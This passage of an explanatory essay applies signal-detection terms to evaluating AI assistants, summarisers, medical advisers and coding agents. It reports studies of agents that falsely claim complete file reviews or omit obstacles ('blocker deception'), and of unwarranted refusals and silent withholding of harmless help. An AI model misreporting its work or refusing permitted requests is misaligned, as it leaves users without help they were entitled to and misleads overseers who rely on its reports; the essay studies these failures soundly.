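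Fact-checking works the same way, with a false claim as the signal. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports how well a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, sorted claims already judged by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. It recognised 92.3% of the 1,958 false or mostly false claims but only 52.2% of the 201 true or mostly true ones. These figures give a PPV of about 95% and an NPV of about 41%, so a claim the model left unflagged was more likely to be false than true. The choice of signal decides which error looks serious, because the model missed 8% of signals here but would have missed 48% with the same output if true claims had been the signal.

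People draw conclusions when a fact-checker says nothing about a claim. *Fact-check?* (2026) describes a 2020 finding by Pennycook and colleagues that labelling some false headlines made unlabelled ones seem more accurate.

### Answerers of factual questions

An assistant that answers factual questions can give the right answer, fabricate an answer or abstain. An evaluator has to decide when the assistant should have answered before classifying these responses as hits, misses, false alarms or correct rejections.

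*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) defines the two errors using a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Answering an unanswerable question is a "false commitment", which corresponds to a false alarm, and abstaining on an answerable one is a "false abstention", which corresponds to a miss. The labels describe the decision to answer, not whether the answer is correct, so a wrong answer to an answerable question still counts as a true commitment.

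*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, in effect treats the model having the right answer as the signal. Its "hallucination rate" is the proportion of wrong guesses among questions for which the model lacks the right answer, so it is a false alarm rate. However, the test cannot distinguish a miss, where the model abstains but would have been right, from a correct abstention, where it would have been wrong.

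Answers such as "possibly 1987, but I'm not sure" need a separate rule. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) proposes counting only confident errors as hallucinations and treating a suitably hedged wrong answer as a hypothesis for the user to consider. This agrees with the definition of a fabrication as something the assistant presents as fact. But an assistant could then avoid every fabrication by hedging every answer, and Yona and colleagues point out that uniform hedging gives the user no information. It is safer to record hedged answers separately and note how many were right.

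### Summarisers and advisers

A summary can easily contain a miss and a false alarm at once, whereas a warning light can make only one of these errors at a time. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes had written from 142 medical consultations. Some notes on telephone consultations described a physical examination that could not have happened. Others left out or misstated allergies and medication.

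For a summariser, the signal is a fact in the source that the reader needs, and a fabrication is a statement that the source does not support. Evaluators count omissions relative to a list of facts from the source, and fabrications relative to the claims in the summary. Asgari and colleagues (2025), cited by Fox and colleagues, counted omissions per sentence of the transcript and hallucinations per sentence of the note.

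A checker has to list the source facts before checking the answer. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain that an omission leaves no text for a checker to point at. They propose listing the facts that the transcript establishes and then looking for each one in the note. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), a small AI model that reviewed draft answer keys without such a list caught 70.6% of the items that researchers had wrongly added but only 10.0% of those they had removed.

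Fabrications pose a different problem because a summary could invent any number of things. An evaluator can't count the inventions a summary avoided, so there is no false alarm rate in the strict sense. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a radiology study of how well readers spot abnormalities outside the colon on low-dose CT scans, deals with this by plotting the share of abnormalities found against the average number of false marks per case, which has no upper limit. An evaluator can likewise report fabrications per summary, or as a share of the claims made.

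When an assistant gives advice, the natural unit for counting errors is the recommended action. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used 100 cases based on real requests from doctors for a specialist's advice. They compiled 4,249 possible actions, and three physicians rated each one on a nine-point scale. Failing to recommend an action that scored 7 or more was an error of omission, and recommending one that scored 3 or less was an error of commission. Scores of 4 to 6 counted as neither. Both terms refer here to the machine's errors, whereas Skitka used them for the user's. Because the list of actions was fixed, correct omissions can also be counted, such as not suggesting opioids for a simple urinary infection.

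Matching free text to such a list still takes judgement. Physicians could mark two antibiotics as acceptable alternatives, so an assistant didn't have to recommend both. Wu and colleagues found that their automated grader often scored an action as omitted when the answer implied it without stating it.

### Agents that report on their work

A coding agent edits files and runs commands by itself, then usually reports what it did. This report summarizes the agent's own log. The signal is anything the user needs to know about the work, including any failure. One user quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise.

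Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, sorted agents' reports into categories close to the four outcomes. They gave agents sets of files to review and checked the logs for which files each agent had opened. In 366 of 1,140 runs, the agent had seen at least one distinctive line of every file, so there was no gap to report. In the other 774, the agent admitted the gap 152 times (a hit), failed to mention it 213 times (a miss) and falsely claimed a complete review 409 times.

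Those 409 reports are fabrications, but they are also misses, because the claim of a complete review conceals the unread files. Both errors also occur together when an assistant gives a wrong answer to a question it could have answered, or when a scribe records the wrong allergy. In each case, a false statement replaces a true one. The user's two responses also occur together. A developer who releases code because the agent reported that every file passed is complying with a false claim and also relying on the absence of reported problems in the files the agent never read.

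The quality of an agent's report is separate from the quality of its work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately or a successful one inaccurately. They label a report unfaithful if the log contradicts or doesn't support a claim in it. This rule would probably miss a failure that the agent doesn't mention, because the report makes no claim about it. Smyth and colleagues could count such omissions because they knew which files each agent was supposed to read.

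### The mapping by role

| Role | Signal | Hit | Miss | False alarm | Correct silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | A defect or a false claim | Flags it | Does not flag it | Flags something sound | Leaves something sound unflagged |
| Answerer | A right answer that the assistant could give | Gives it | Abstains anyway | Fabricates an answer | Abstains for lack of a right answer |
| Summariser | A fact in the source that the reader needs | States it | Omits it | States something the source does not support | Leaves out a fact the reader does not need |
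| Adviser | An action that the user should take | Recommends it | Omits it | Recommends an inappropriate action | Does not recommend an inappropriate action |
| Reporting agent | Anything the user needs to know about the work | Reports it, including failures | Leaves out a failure | Claims work or success that the log does not support | Leaves out routine detail |

An assistant may play several of these roles in one conversation. A coding agent that finds a bug, fixes it and describes the fix is first a detector and then a reporter, and an evaluator should score the two roles separately.

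### Choosing the unit

A sensible rule is to judge the smallest piece of output that the user can accept or reject separately. Doctors can follow one recommendation and ignore the next, so the right unit for medical advice is each recommended action. Someone who reads only the last line of an agent's report before deciding whether to approve the work is in effect accepting or rejecting the whole report, so the right unit there is the report.

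The error rate depends heavily on whether errors are counted per claim, per sentence or per document. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of 435 reports, but that figure doesn't show what share of all the claims were unfaithful. Longer reports also have more chances to include an unfaithful claim. In medical summarisation, published hallucination rates run from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The lowest figure matches the per-sentence rate that Asgari and colleagues gave, and counting the same errors per note would give a higher rate.

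Smaller units create a risk of counting the same error twice. In their census of scribes, Fox and colleagues ran twelve searches for errors and often found the same error in more than one. Their 618 verified findings came to about 265 distinct errors by one method of grouping and between 352 and 529 by another. They based their headline rate on notes because a note with a failure counts once, no matter how many searches found the failure.

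### Two readings of a refusal

An unwarranted refusal does not fit the table because it is an error in two different decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the five review tasks that Smyth and colleagues set, all of them legitimate requests that mentioned security or risk. When an assistant decides whether to refuse a request on safety grounds, the signal is a dangerous request, so refusing a harmless one is a false alarm and answering a dangerous one is a miss.

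For the user, the signal is the help they needed, so a refusal is a miss. Lowering the safety rule's threshold so that weaker signs of danger trigger it reduces missed dangers but increases refusals of needed help. An evaluator who reports a "miss rate" for an assistant with safety rules has to say which of these it counts.

Unlike an omission, this miss is visible to the user. Someone whose request for a security review is refused knows that the code has not been reviewed and can look for help elsewhere. Someone who receives a review of half the files, with no mention of the rest, does not know that the other half still needs review. A partial refusal is visible if the assistant says which part of the request it is declining, but if it answers only the part it considers safe and does not say so, the user is left with an omission. An abstention is as visible as a refusal, although the assistant's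 stated reason is a lack of knowledge rather than a concern about danger.

Tests of refusals need harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. Smyth and colleagues left refused tasks out of their counts, which is reasonable in a study of false reports, but their results for Gemini therefore cover only the two tasks it accepted.

### Where the analogy strains

The analogy with alarms is weakest when the system is silent. An unlit warning lamp is a single, recognisable state, and users can learn how far to trust it, but an assistant that is silent about one fact is usually making statements about others. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) contrasts the bounded predictions of older decision aids with the open-ended claims and summaries of generative AI, which may look complete even when the system has given no adequate grounds for relying on them.

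Wu and colleagues make the same point about medical advice, where an incomplete answer looks just like a comprehensive one to users who trust it. An answer can also mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) gives the example of a response that presents only one side of conflicting evidence.

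Some experimental evidence suggests that readers overlook omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. Readers reported an error in 66.3% of explanations with an invented detail but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of the apparent detections were probably luck. A confident tone made readers less likely to report errors. Moral judgements are an unusual test because readers can't look up the right answer, but the same is true of many questions people ask an assistant.

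In most of the alarm experiments, participants could look at the gauge or the image themselves. Users of an assistant often have nothing comparable to check. Someone who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer, and someone who asks for a summary wants to avoid reading the document. Readers of the same text can also differ in what they can check. A doctor who signs an AI-written note was at the consultation and may remember that no examination took place, but a colleague who reads the note a year later has only the note.

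Judging what a summary missed is also harder than judging whether an engine has failed, because what a summary should have included is partly a matter of opinion. A concise medical note may rightly leave out much of what the patient said. In their paper on AI judges, Fox and colleagues report that two models grading the importance of details without written criteria agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was higher with a written rubric, at 0.66, but the models and the details they graded were different.

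Using an expert's summary as the standard doesn't settle what counts as a miss or a false alarm. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written reference notes with the transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a detector that learns which facts matter from summaries that clinicians wrote before AI models were widespread. This is practical, but such a detector will classify facts that clinicians habitually leave out as unimportant, even if recording them would benefit patients.

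The number of errors counted also depends on how strictly reviewers apply the standard. In the scribe census, Fox and colleagues had one AI model review the same suspected errors under two instructions. It upheld 9.3% of them when told to reject any that it could defensibly reject, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. Readers therefore need to know the reviewers' instructions to interpret a count of misses or false alarms.

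Some researchers think these differences mean that the older methods need adapting. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* argues that existing measures of reliance assume that advice is either right or wrong and that somebody knows which. But people may go back and forth with an assistant for an hour, adopt its topic but not its facts, or accept its argument and reject its recommendation. There may be no single moment of decision, and advice about a relationship or a career may have no correct answer.

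But most of these objections concern the conversation as a whole, and they lose much of their force once the evaluator specifies a role and a unit. The same paper concedes that factual answers and code can be checked against established standards. Even in open-ended chat, an evaluator can isolate particular decisions. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) treats an assistant's use of a user's known preferences as a detection task, in which applying a relevant preference is a hit and applying an irrelevant one is a false alarm. The researchers could then distinguish a change in sensitivity from a change in threshold by checking whether hits rose along with false alarms.

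This reply is convincing when someone can state in advance what a good answer would contain. When nobody can, as with some advice, it would be better not to sort answers into the four outcomes than to guess. The reply also does not show that users treat gaps in prose as they treat an unlit warning lamp, which experiments would have to test.

### A worked example

Suppose an inspector's report on a rented flat contains ten facts, and the tenant needs all of them. An assistant's summary states eight of them correctly. It leaves out a high gas reading and a broken window latch, and it adds that the wiring passed a safety test, which the report does not mention.

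| Unit | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole summary | Summaries free of errors | 0 of 1 |
| Claim in the summary | Claims that the report supports | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Fact in the report | Facts that the summary states | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The summary fails when scored as a whole answer. It would also fail if it had left nothing out, or if it had invented six facts instead of one. Separate yes-or-no marks for fabrication and omission would show that it contains both, but not how many of each.

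The summary has a PPV of 89% and a hit rate of 80% when scored by claim. The two percentages have different denominators, so their average would have no clear meaning.

The results also depend on what the tenant needs. If only six of the ten facts matter, including the gas reading but not the latch, the summary states five of the six needed facts (83%), and leaving out the latch becomes a correct silence. Three of its eight true claims are then padding, which wastes the tenant's time.

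Now suppose the summary had not mentioned the wiring but had given the gas reading as normal. It would still contain one false claim and lack two of the ten facts, so the scores in the table would be the same. But the false reading and the missing reading would be a single mistake, so an evaluator who added up the errors would count three errors when the assistant had made only two.

In the original version, a tenant who decides not to have the wiring tested is complying with a fabrication. A tenant who lights the stove because the summary mentions no gas problem is relying on an omission. If the assistant had refused to summarise the report, the tenant would have had none of the ten facts but would have known to read it.

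## Counting omissions and fabrications separately

The tenant could find the fabrication about the wiring by looking up each of the summary's claims in the inspector's report. That check would not turn up the high gas reading, because the summary doesn't mention gas. Counting both kinds of error therefore takes two checks, each with its own reference material.

### What each check needs

To count fabrications, an evaluator checks each claim in the answer. Claims in a summary or a medical note have to match the source. An answer to a general question may have no single source, so the evaluator has to find out whether each claim is true.

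To count omissions, an evaluator needs a list of required items before seeing the answer. An evaluator who reads the answer first is likely to think mainly about the topics it covers, and may mistake a fluent answer for a complete one. Making the list in advance also lets the evaluator judge every assistant by the same standard. But such lists take a lot of work to compile. The one that Wu and colleagues made for medical advice averages about 42 actions per case.

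Counting only fabrications, which are easier to check than omissions, favours assistants that say little, since even an empty summary would score perfectly. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* tested older models on the records of intensive care patients, and all four hallucinations came from GPT-4. The summaries by ChatGPT and Llama 2 contained none, but they were less comprehensive, and the researchers point out that these summaries had fewer factual statements that could be wrong.

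### Precision and recall

Two standard measures, precision and recall, distinguish the two kinds of error. Precision is the share of the items in an answer that are correct, and recall is the share of the needed items that the answer states.

Precision = right items stated ÷ all items stated

Recall = needed items stated ÷ all needed items

Alarm researchers call precision the PPV and recall the hit rate. For the summary of the flat, these were 89% and 80%. Both figures give a gas leak, which could kill the tenant, the same weight as a broken latch.

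Severity weights can correct for this. Suppose a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one, and a moderate error 8 times as much. Omitting the gas reading would be a severe error, omitting the latch would be moderate, and omitting any of the other eight facts would be mild. The false claim that the wiring passed a safety test is a moderate error.

| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
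| Precision | 8 ÷ 9 = 89% | 8 ÷ (8 + 8) = 50% |
| Recall | 8 ÷ 10 = 80% | 8 ÷ (8 + 24 + 8) = 20% |

If the summary had given the gas reading and left out one of the mild facts instead, its unweighted recall would still be 80%, but its weighted recall would be 31 ÷ 40, or about 78%.

Measuring both errors also helps show whether a new system is better or just readier to state things. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* compared the advice of single models and teams of models on treating strokes. The teams look like a real improvement because they had both a lower hallucination rate (20.6% against 33.6%) and a lower omission rate (24.5% against 38.5%).

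### Omissions in medical advice

NOHARM, the benchmark that Wu and colleagues built from doctors' requests for specialist advice, measures both kinds of error, weighted by severity. To list the possible actions, the researchers asked eight AI models for both appropriate and inappropriate recommendations on each of the 100 cases, which produced 17,278 suggestions. A physician used two models to help merge the duplicates, leaving 4,249 actions. Three physicians rated each action without seeing one another's ratings. On actions that were appropriate or inappropriate, their scores fell within a three-point range 95.5% of the time.

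The researchers asked for bad recommendations as well as good ones, which gave them a way to detect harmful advice. But if all eight models missed an action, it may never have reached the list, and a model isn't penalized for omitting an unlisted action. Precision has a similar gap. It covers only recommendations that match something on the list, so it could leave out bad advice that nobody anticipated.

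The ratings also determine severity. On the nine-point scale, leaving out an action rated 9 is a severe omission, and recommending one rated 1 is a severe commission. Ratings of 8 and 2 mark moderate errors, and ratings of 7 and 3 mark mild ones. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so; otherwise, it drops to moderate. Mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24, as in the example of the flat. A partly correct recommendation, such as the right drug at a different dose, earns half credit.

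The 2026 version of the benchmark has 1,100 tasks. It adds ten variants of each case that change details specialists judged irrelevant to the advice. All the models did worse on these variants. The main results cover 20 notable language models and four clinical tools that search medical literature or guidelines before answering.

Following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so the worst system made severe errors in about two thirds as many cases as a doctor who took no action. A doctor who does nothing can only make omissions, so no omission could count as severe in the other 63% of cases.

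More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and nearly all the models had lower recall than precision. A test that looked only for dangerous recommendations would have missed most of the potential for severe harm.

The first version of the paper, from 2025, attributed 76.6% of errors to omissions. The two figures describe different models and different sets of tasks, so the increase does not show that models have begun to leave out more. In the 2026 results, omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models than in stronger ones, so replacing a few of the tested models could change the overall figure.

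Some omissions may reflect different ideas of what the assistant's job was. Many concerned counselling and follow-up, and Wu and colleagues think it plausible that neither models nor generalist doctors treat these as their responsibility when answering such a request. A prompt that asked for complete recommendations improved the general models' scores but lowered those of the clinical tools, probably because the tools' developers had already tuned their instructions. A general model's omission rate therefore depends partly on how the user phrases the request.

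The scores also measure potential harm in selected cases, not how often patients come to harm. They don't measure what doctors do with incomplete advice, which the researchers studied in a randomised experiment.

### Omissions in clinical notes

AI scribes have a narrower task, because everything they should write down comes from one consultation. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) cites a study in which Asgari and colleagues reviewed 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. They also reported an omission rate of 3.45%.

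The omission rate is slightly more than twice the hallucination rate, but it is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, which are usually much longer than the notes. If the transcripts had three times as many sentences as the notes, there would be about seven omissions for every hallucination.

Notes with an omission rate of 3.45% could still lack important information, because much of what people say in a consultation does not belong in the note. Suppose a transcript has 120 sentences, 20 of which contain something the note needs, and the scribe leaves out four of those 20. The omission rate per transcript sentence is 3.3%, but the scribe has missed a fifth of what the note needed.

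Reviewers can also judge omissions without a list, which is quicker but less reliable. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at a Californian health system tried an AI scribe for two months and rated 356 of their own draft notes. They reported omissions in 64 notes (18%) and hallucinations in 41 (11.5%).

The physicians counted a note as having an omission if the draft left out something they would have included. They typically made this judgment about four hours after the visit, and filling in the survey took a median of 38 seconds. They could easily have overlooked facts they had forgotten, which would make the 18% figure too low. On the other hand, some of the omissions may have been matters of personal style.

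The survey also had a category for "accidental inclusions", in which the scribe misused something from the real conversation. One note recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Physicians reported such errors in 33 notes. Many of these errors put a false statement in the record, as hallucinations do. Adding all 33 to the 41 reports of hallucinations would give 74 reports of false content, more than the 64 of omissions. But some inclusions were only irrelevant, such as a remark about the patient's ability to use a computer, so the number of reports of false content lies between 41 and 74.

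A rating scale gives even less detail. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, asked clinicians in Hawaii to rate 494 AI-written notes for accuracy and thoroughness on separate five-point scales. Clinicians gave one of the top two ratings to 86.6% of the notes for accuracy and 82.5% for thoroughness. Separate scales distinguish the two kinds of error, but the ratings do not show how many facts were wrong or missing, or whether a highly rated note lacked something important.

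### When fabrications outnumber omissions

One documentation task showed the opposite balance of omissions and fabrications. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) tested a scribe on medication histories, in which a pharmacist asks a patient what medicines they take and how. Ten pharmacists acted out the interviews and recorded them with camera glasses. The scribe, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then filled in a form with fixed fields, such as the name, strength and dose of each medicine.

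The researchers compared the results with forms completed by pharmacists. A second pharmacist had reviewed these forms and flagged 45 entries, 11 of which needed changing. Across 100 interviews, the scribe got 2,114 of 2,160 items right. Of its 46 errors, 36 were commissions and 10 were omissions. The commissions included nine wrong dates of birth and a prawn allergy recorded as no known allergy.

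When the researchers gave the scribe only the sound from the same interviews, it made 52 commission errors and 358 omissions. Most of the omissions were of a medicine's strength and form, which appear on the packet but people often do not say aloud. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the audio version because the researchers had refined the prompt using video. Even so, the lack of visual information is a more likely reason for such a large difference than a poorly tuned prompt.

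The reference forms included what the pharmacists could see as well as hear. If they had covered only what people said aloud, many of the 358 blanks would not have counted as omissions.

These omissions were also easier to notice than most, because Menz and colleagues counted an omission when the scribe marked an item as missing although it was present. A pharmacist who sees the strength marked as missing can look at the packet, so these errors are closer to abstentions than to facts left out of a summary without any sign.

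| Task | Reference for omissions | False content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist advice (Wu and colleagues) | List of rated actions | Under 20% of severe errors | Over 80% of severe errors |
| Consultation notes (Asgari and colleagues) | Transcript | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Consultation notes (Taylor and colleagues) | Physician's own judgement | Hallucinations in 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes |
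| Medication histories with video (Menz and colleagues) | Pharmacists' completed forms | 36 items | 10 items |
| Medication histories with sound only (Menz and colleagues) | Pharmacists' completed forms | 52 items | 358 items |

The fixed form probably explains much of the difference. It lists the items to record, so the scribe may fill in a field wrongly or leave it blank, but is unlikely to overlook it altogether. A doctor's open request for advice includes no such list, so the assistant has to work out which of dozens of possible actions matter. An ordinary consultation note is also fairly open-ended. Menz and colleagues cite an evaluation of 14 notes from an audio-only scribe that found more than 20 errors per note, over 80% of them omissions.

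But a form helps only if the assistant has the information to complete it, as the audio version shows. The balance also depends on how much the evaluator expects. An evaluator whose benchmark lists every useful piece of counselling will count more omissions than one whose benchmark lists only tests and drugs. So a hospital that finds few omissions in a model's medication histories should not assume that the same model will give complete advice.

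### Obstacles that agents do not report

AI agents can also leave out problems they encounter while working. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two models released in November 2026 more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, in two tests. Adding instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the company's overall assessment that both models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

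OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception", a term that suggests an intent to mislead. An evaluator can count omissions without judging intent, by checking whether the agent encountered an obstacle and whether its report mentions it.

The simplest way to measure omissions is to plant an obstacle. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to update ten files and deletes one of them beforehand. A good report must mention the missing file, and the evaluator can check the agent's log to see whether it tried to open that file. Recall is the share of runs with a known obstacle in which the agent reported it.

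In the file-review tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents admitted the gap in 152 of the 774 incomplete reviews, a recall of about 20%. A checker that looked only for false statements would have missed the 213 reports that did not mention the gap.

The evaluator also needs some runs in which nothing goes wrong, because an instruction to report obstacles could lead agents to mention trivial or imaginary ones. Users might then stop reading the warnings. This problem would show up in the precision of the reported obstacles but not in recall.

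The effect of the Codex instructions suggests that the agents often had the necessary information but left it out of the report. Similarly, in NOHARM, general models gave better advice when the prompt asked for completeness. In the audio-only medication histories, by contrast, no instruction could have supplied a drug strength that nobody had said aloud.

### Long answers and trivial errors

A list of required items can encourage padding. Adding a sentence to an answer never reduces its recall, so an evaluator who measures only recall will favour an assistant that mentions everything it can. Precision should discourage this, but its effect depends on the weights. In NOHARM, recommending an action that the physicians rated as neither clearly good nor clearly bad weighs a third as much as a mild error and 1/72 as much as a severe omission. The ratings also ignored financial cost, so an assistant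 that recommends several unnecessary but harmless tests loses little.

Wu and colleagues checked whether long answers had an unfair advantage by reducing the recall of any answer longer than the longest expert reference. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But the prompt asked for about 200 words, so there was probably little excess length to penalise. The result is weaker evidence about the long answers people may receive when they set no limit.

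Trivial errors can also distort the counts. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of AI summaries of 100 emergency visits, found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. It also found signs that different types of error tended to occur in different parts of a summary, so a reviewer who checks only one part could misjudge how common each type is. Few studies consider the consequences of errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

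The physicians in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues did rate the severity of each error, from negligible (0) to a serious and imminent risk (5):

| Severity | Notes with omissions | Notes with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 12 | 14 |
| 1 or 2 | 45 | 18 |
| Total | 64 | 41 |

Omissions were more common, but 9 of the 41 hallucinations (22%) were serious, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions (11%). Which kind of error was worse overall depends on how the ratings are weighted. If each error counts in proportion to its rating, omissions were worse, by 129 points to 109. If ratings of 1 and 2 count as mild, 3 as moderate, and 4 and 5 as severe, hallucinations were worse under NOHARM's weights of 1, 8 and 24, by 346 points to 309.

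No set of weights is obviously correct. Wu and colleagues chose the lowest weights that kept the ranking of models stable, so the 24-to-1 ratio between severe and mild harm does not measure how much worse severe harm is. The severity ratings in the pilot were the physicians' personal judgements, and a difference of two serious errors could easily be chance. The pilot therefore supports the claim that omissions were more common, but not a firm conclusion about which kind of error put patients at greater risk.

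## Measuring unwarranted refusals and withheld answers

An assistant may also leave something out because its developer trained it to avoid dangerous subjects. If the request was harmless, the user loses help for no good reason. Evaluators usually look for this by counting refusals, but an assistant can withhold an answer without refusing.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process. The programmer wants to stop a running program, but the wording resembles a question about killing a snake. Rejecting a harmless request like this is called over-refusal, and stronger safety training can make it more common.

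Refusal tests therefore use both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that rejected everything would score perfectly on the harmful prompts, but *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) points out that it would be useless. A model that never refused would score perfectly on the harmless prompts. Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, an early test of over-refusal, in 2023 to find what they called exaggerated safety behaviours. Cui and colleagues followed with OR-Bench in 2024.

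Some newer tests still find very high rates of unwarranted refusal. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take spoken requests, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of the harmless requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. These requests were meant to sound harmful, so the figures do not measure how often the models refuse in ordinary use. The rates also changed noticeably with the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. A prompt urging scrutiny made some models refuse more, but had little effect on others or reduced their refusals in certain categories.

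Results also depend on the grader, because judges can disagree about whether a borderline answer is harmful. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of models with downloadable weights, used two AI judges from different families for this reason.

### Refusal rates in system cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives results for harmful requests alongside results for harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Both sets of requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic tested the models both without a system prompt and with the one it uses on claude.ai, its consumer service.

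| | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, no system prompt | 3.06% | 0.01% |
| Fable 5, claude.ai | 1.49% | 0.49% |
| Opus 4.8, no system prompt | 2.54% | 0.35% |
| Opus 4.8, claude.ai | 1.21% | 0.49% |
| Sonnet 4.6, no system prompt | 2.29% | 0.40% |
| Sonnet 4.6, claude.ai | 1.71% | 0.91% |

With the claude.ai prompt, all three models gave fewer unsafe answers and refused more harmless requests. Fable 5's unsafe answers fell by about half, while its unwarranted refusals rose from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200.

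Even a rate of 1 in 200 can produce many unwarranted refusals if most requests are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects are harmful. At the claude.ai rates, Fable 5 would refuse about 49 of the 9,900 harmless requests and respond safely to about 99 of the harmful ones. Even if all 99 safe responses were refusals, a third of its refusals would be unwarranted.

A new model can also improve on both measures at once. In October, Anthropic (2026) published results from running Claude Haiku 5.5 as a coding agent ten times on each of 61 requests that broke the company's rules and 61 sensitive but permitted security requests. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the forbidden requests, compared with 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones, compared with 88.7%. If every failure to help was a refusal, d′ rose from about 1.6 to 3.3, so the newer model was much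 better at telling the two kinds of request apart. By contrast, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. That looks at least partly like a lower threshold for refusing.

Rates from different system cards are hard to compare because the tests change. Fable 5's rate of unwarranted refusals on claude.ai was 0.49% in the June card but 0.59% in a later card from Anthropic. On the later test, its successor, Fable 5.1, refused 0.34% of harmless requests on claude.ai and none when run without a system prompt.

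Anthropic counts an over-refusal only when the model declines to engage. Fable 5.1 could therefore have scored that zero even if some of its answers to harmless requests left out the part the user needed.

### Open and silent withholding

Suppose someone asks an assistant which household cleaners they should never mix. The question is harmless, but the answer could also help someone who wanted to make a toxic gas. An assistant that is too cautious might respond in any of these ways:

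| Response | What the assistant does | What the user learns about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Declines to answer | The whole answer is missing |
| Open partial answer | Advises opening a window and says it will not name the combinations | The combinations are missing |
| Silent withholding | Advises opening a window and says nothing about combinations | Nothing |

Only silent withholding affects users the way an alarm's miss does, because nothing in the answer prompts them to check the labels or ask elsewhere.

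Common ways of scoring refusals do not clearly separate open refusals from answers that leave something out without saying so. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point severity scale whose second level includes both answers that may omit key details and answers that openly decline the exact request but offer a useful alternative. The paper's training method uses a judge to detect direct refusals, with phrases such as "I'm not allowed to answer that question". An assistant could pass that check by silently omitting the sensitive part, although a second model in the method rewards helpful answers.

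The distinction matters more as developers move from outright refusals to partial answers. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed "safe completions", a training approach that focuses on whether the output is safe. A model trained this way can answer the safe part of a request that it might otherwise have refused. But this replaces an open refusal with silent withholding if the user isn't told what the answer leaves out.

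Anthropic made a similar change to Fable 5's system prompt, which now instructs the model to decline specific guidance on taking illegal drugs while still giving information that could save a life in the moment. Evaluating such an answer requires checking both whether it contains the life-saving information and whether the model says it is withholding the rest.

A developer can also reduce the help a user gets by switching models. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about subjects such as cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's apps pass it to the less capable Opus 4.8 and tell the user. On a benchmark of real-world coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's runs triggered a switch. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, which is the same model without these filters. Many of the switches were probably unnecessary, but a count of refusals could miss them because Opus 4.8 took over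 the work.

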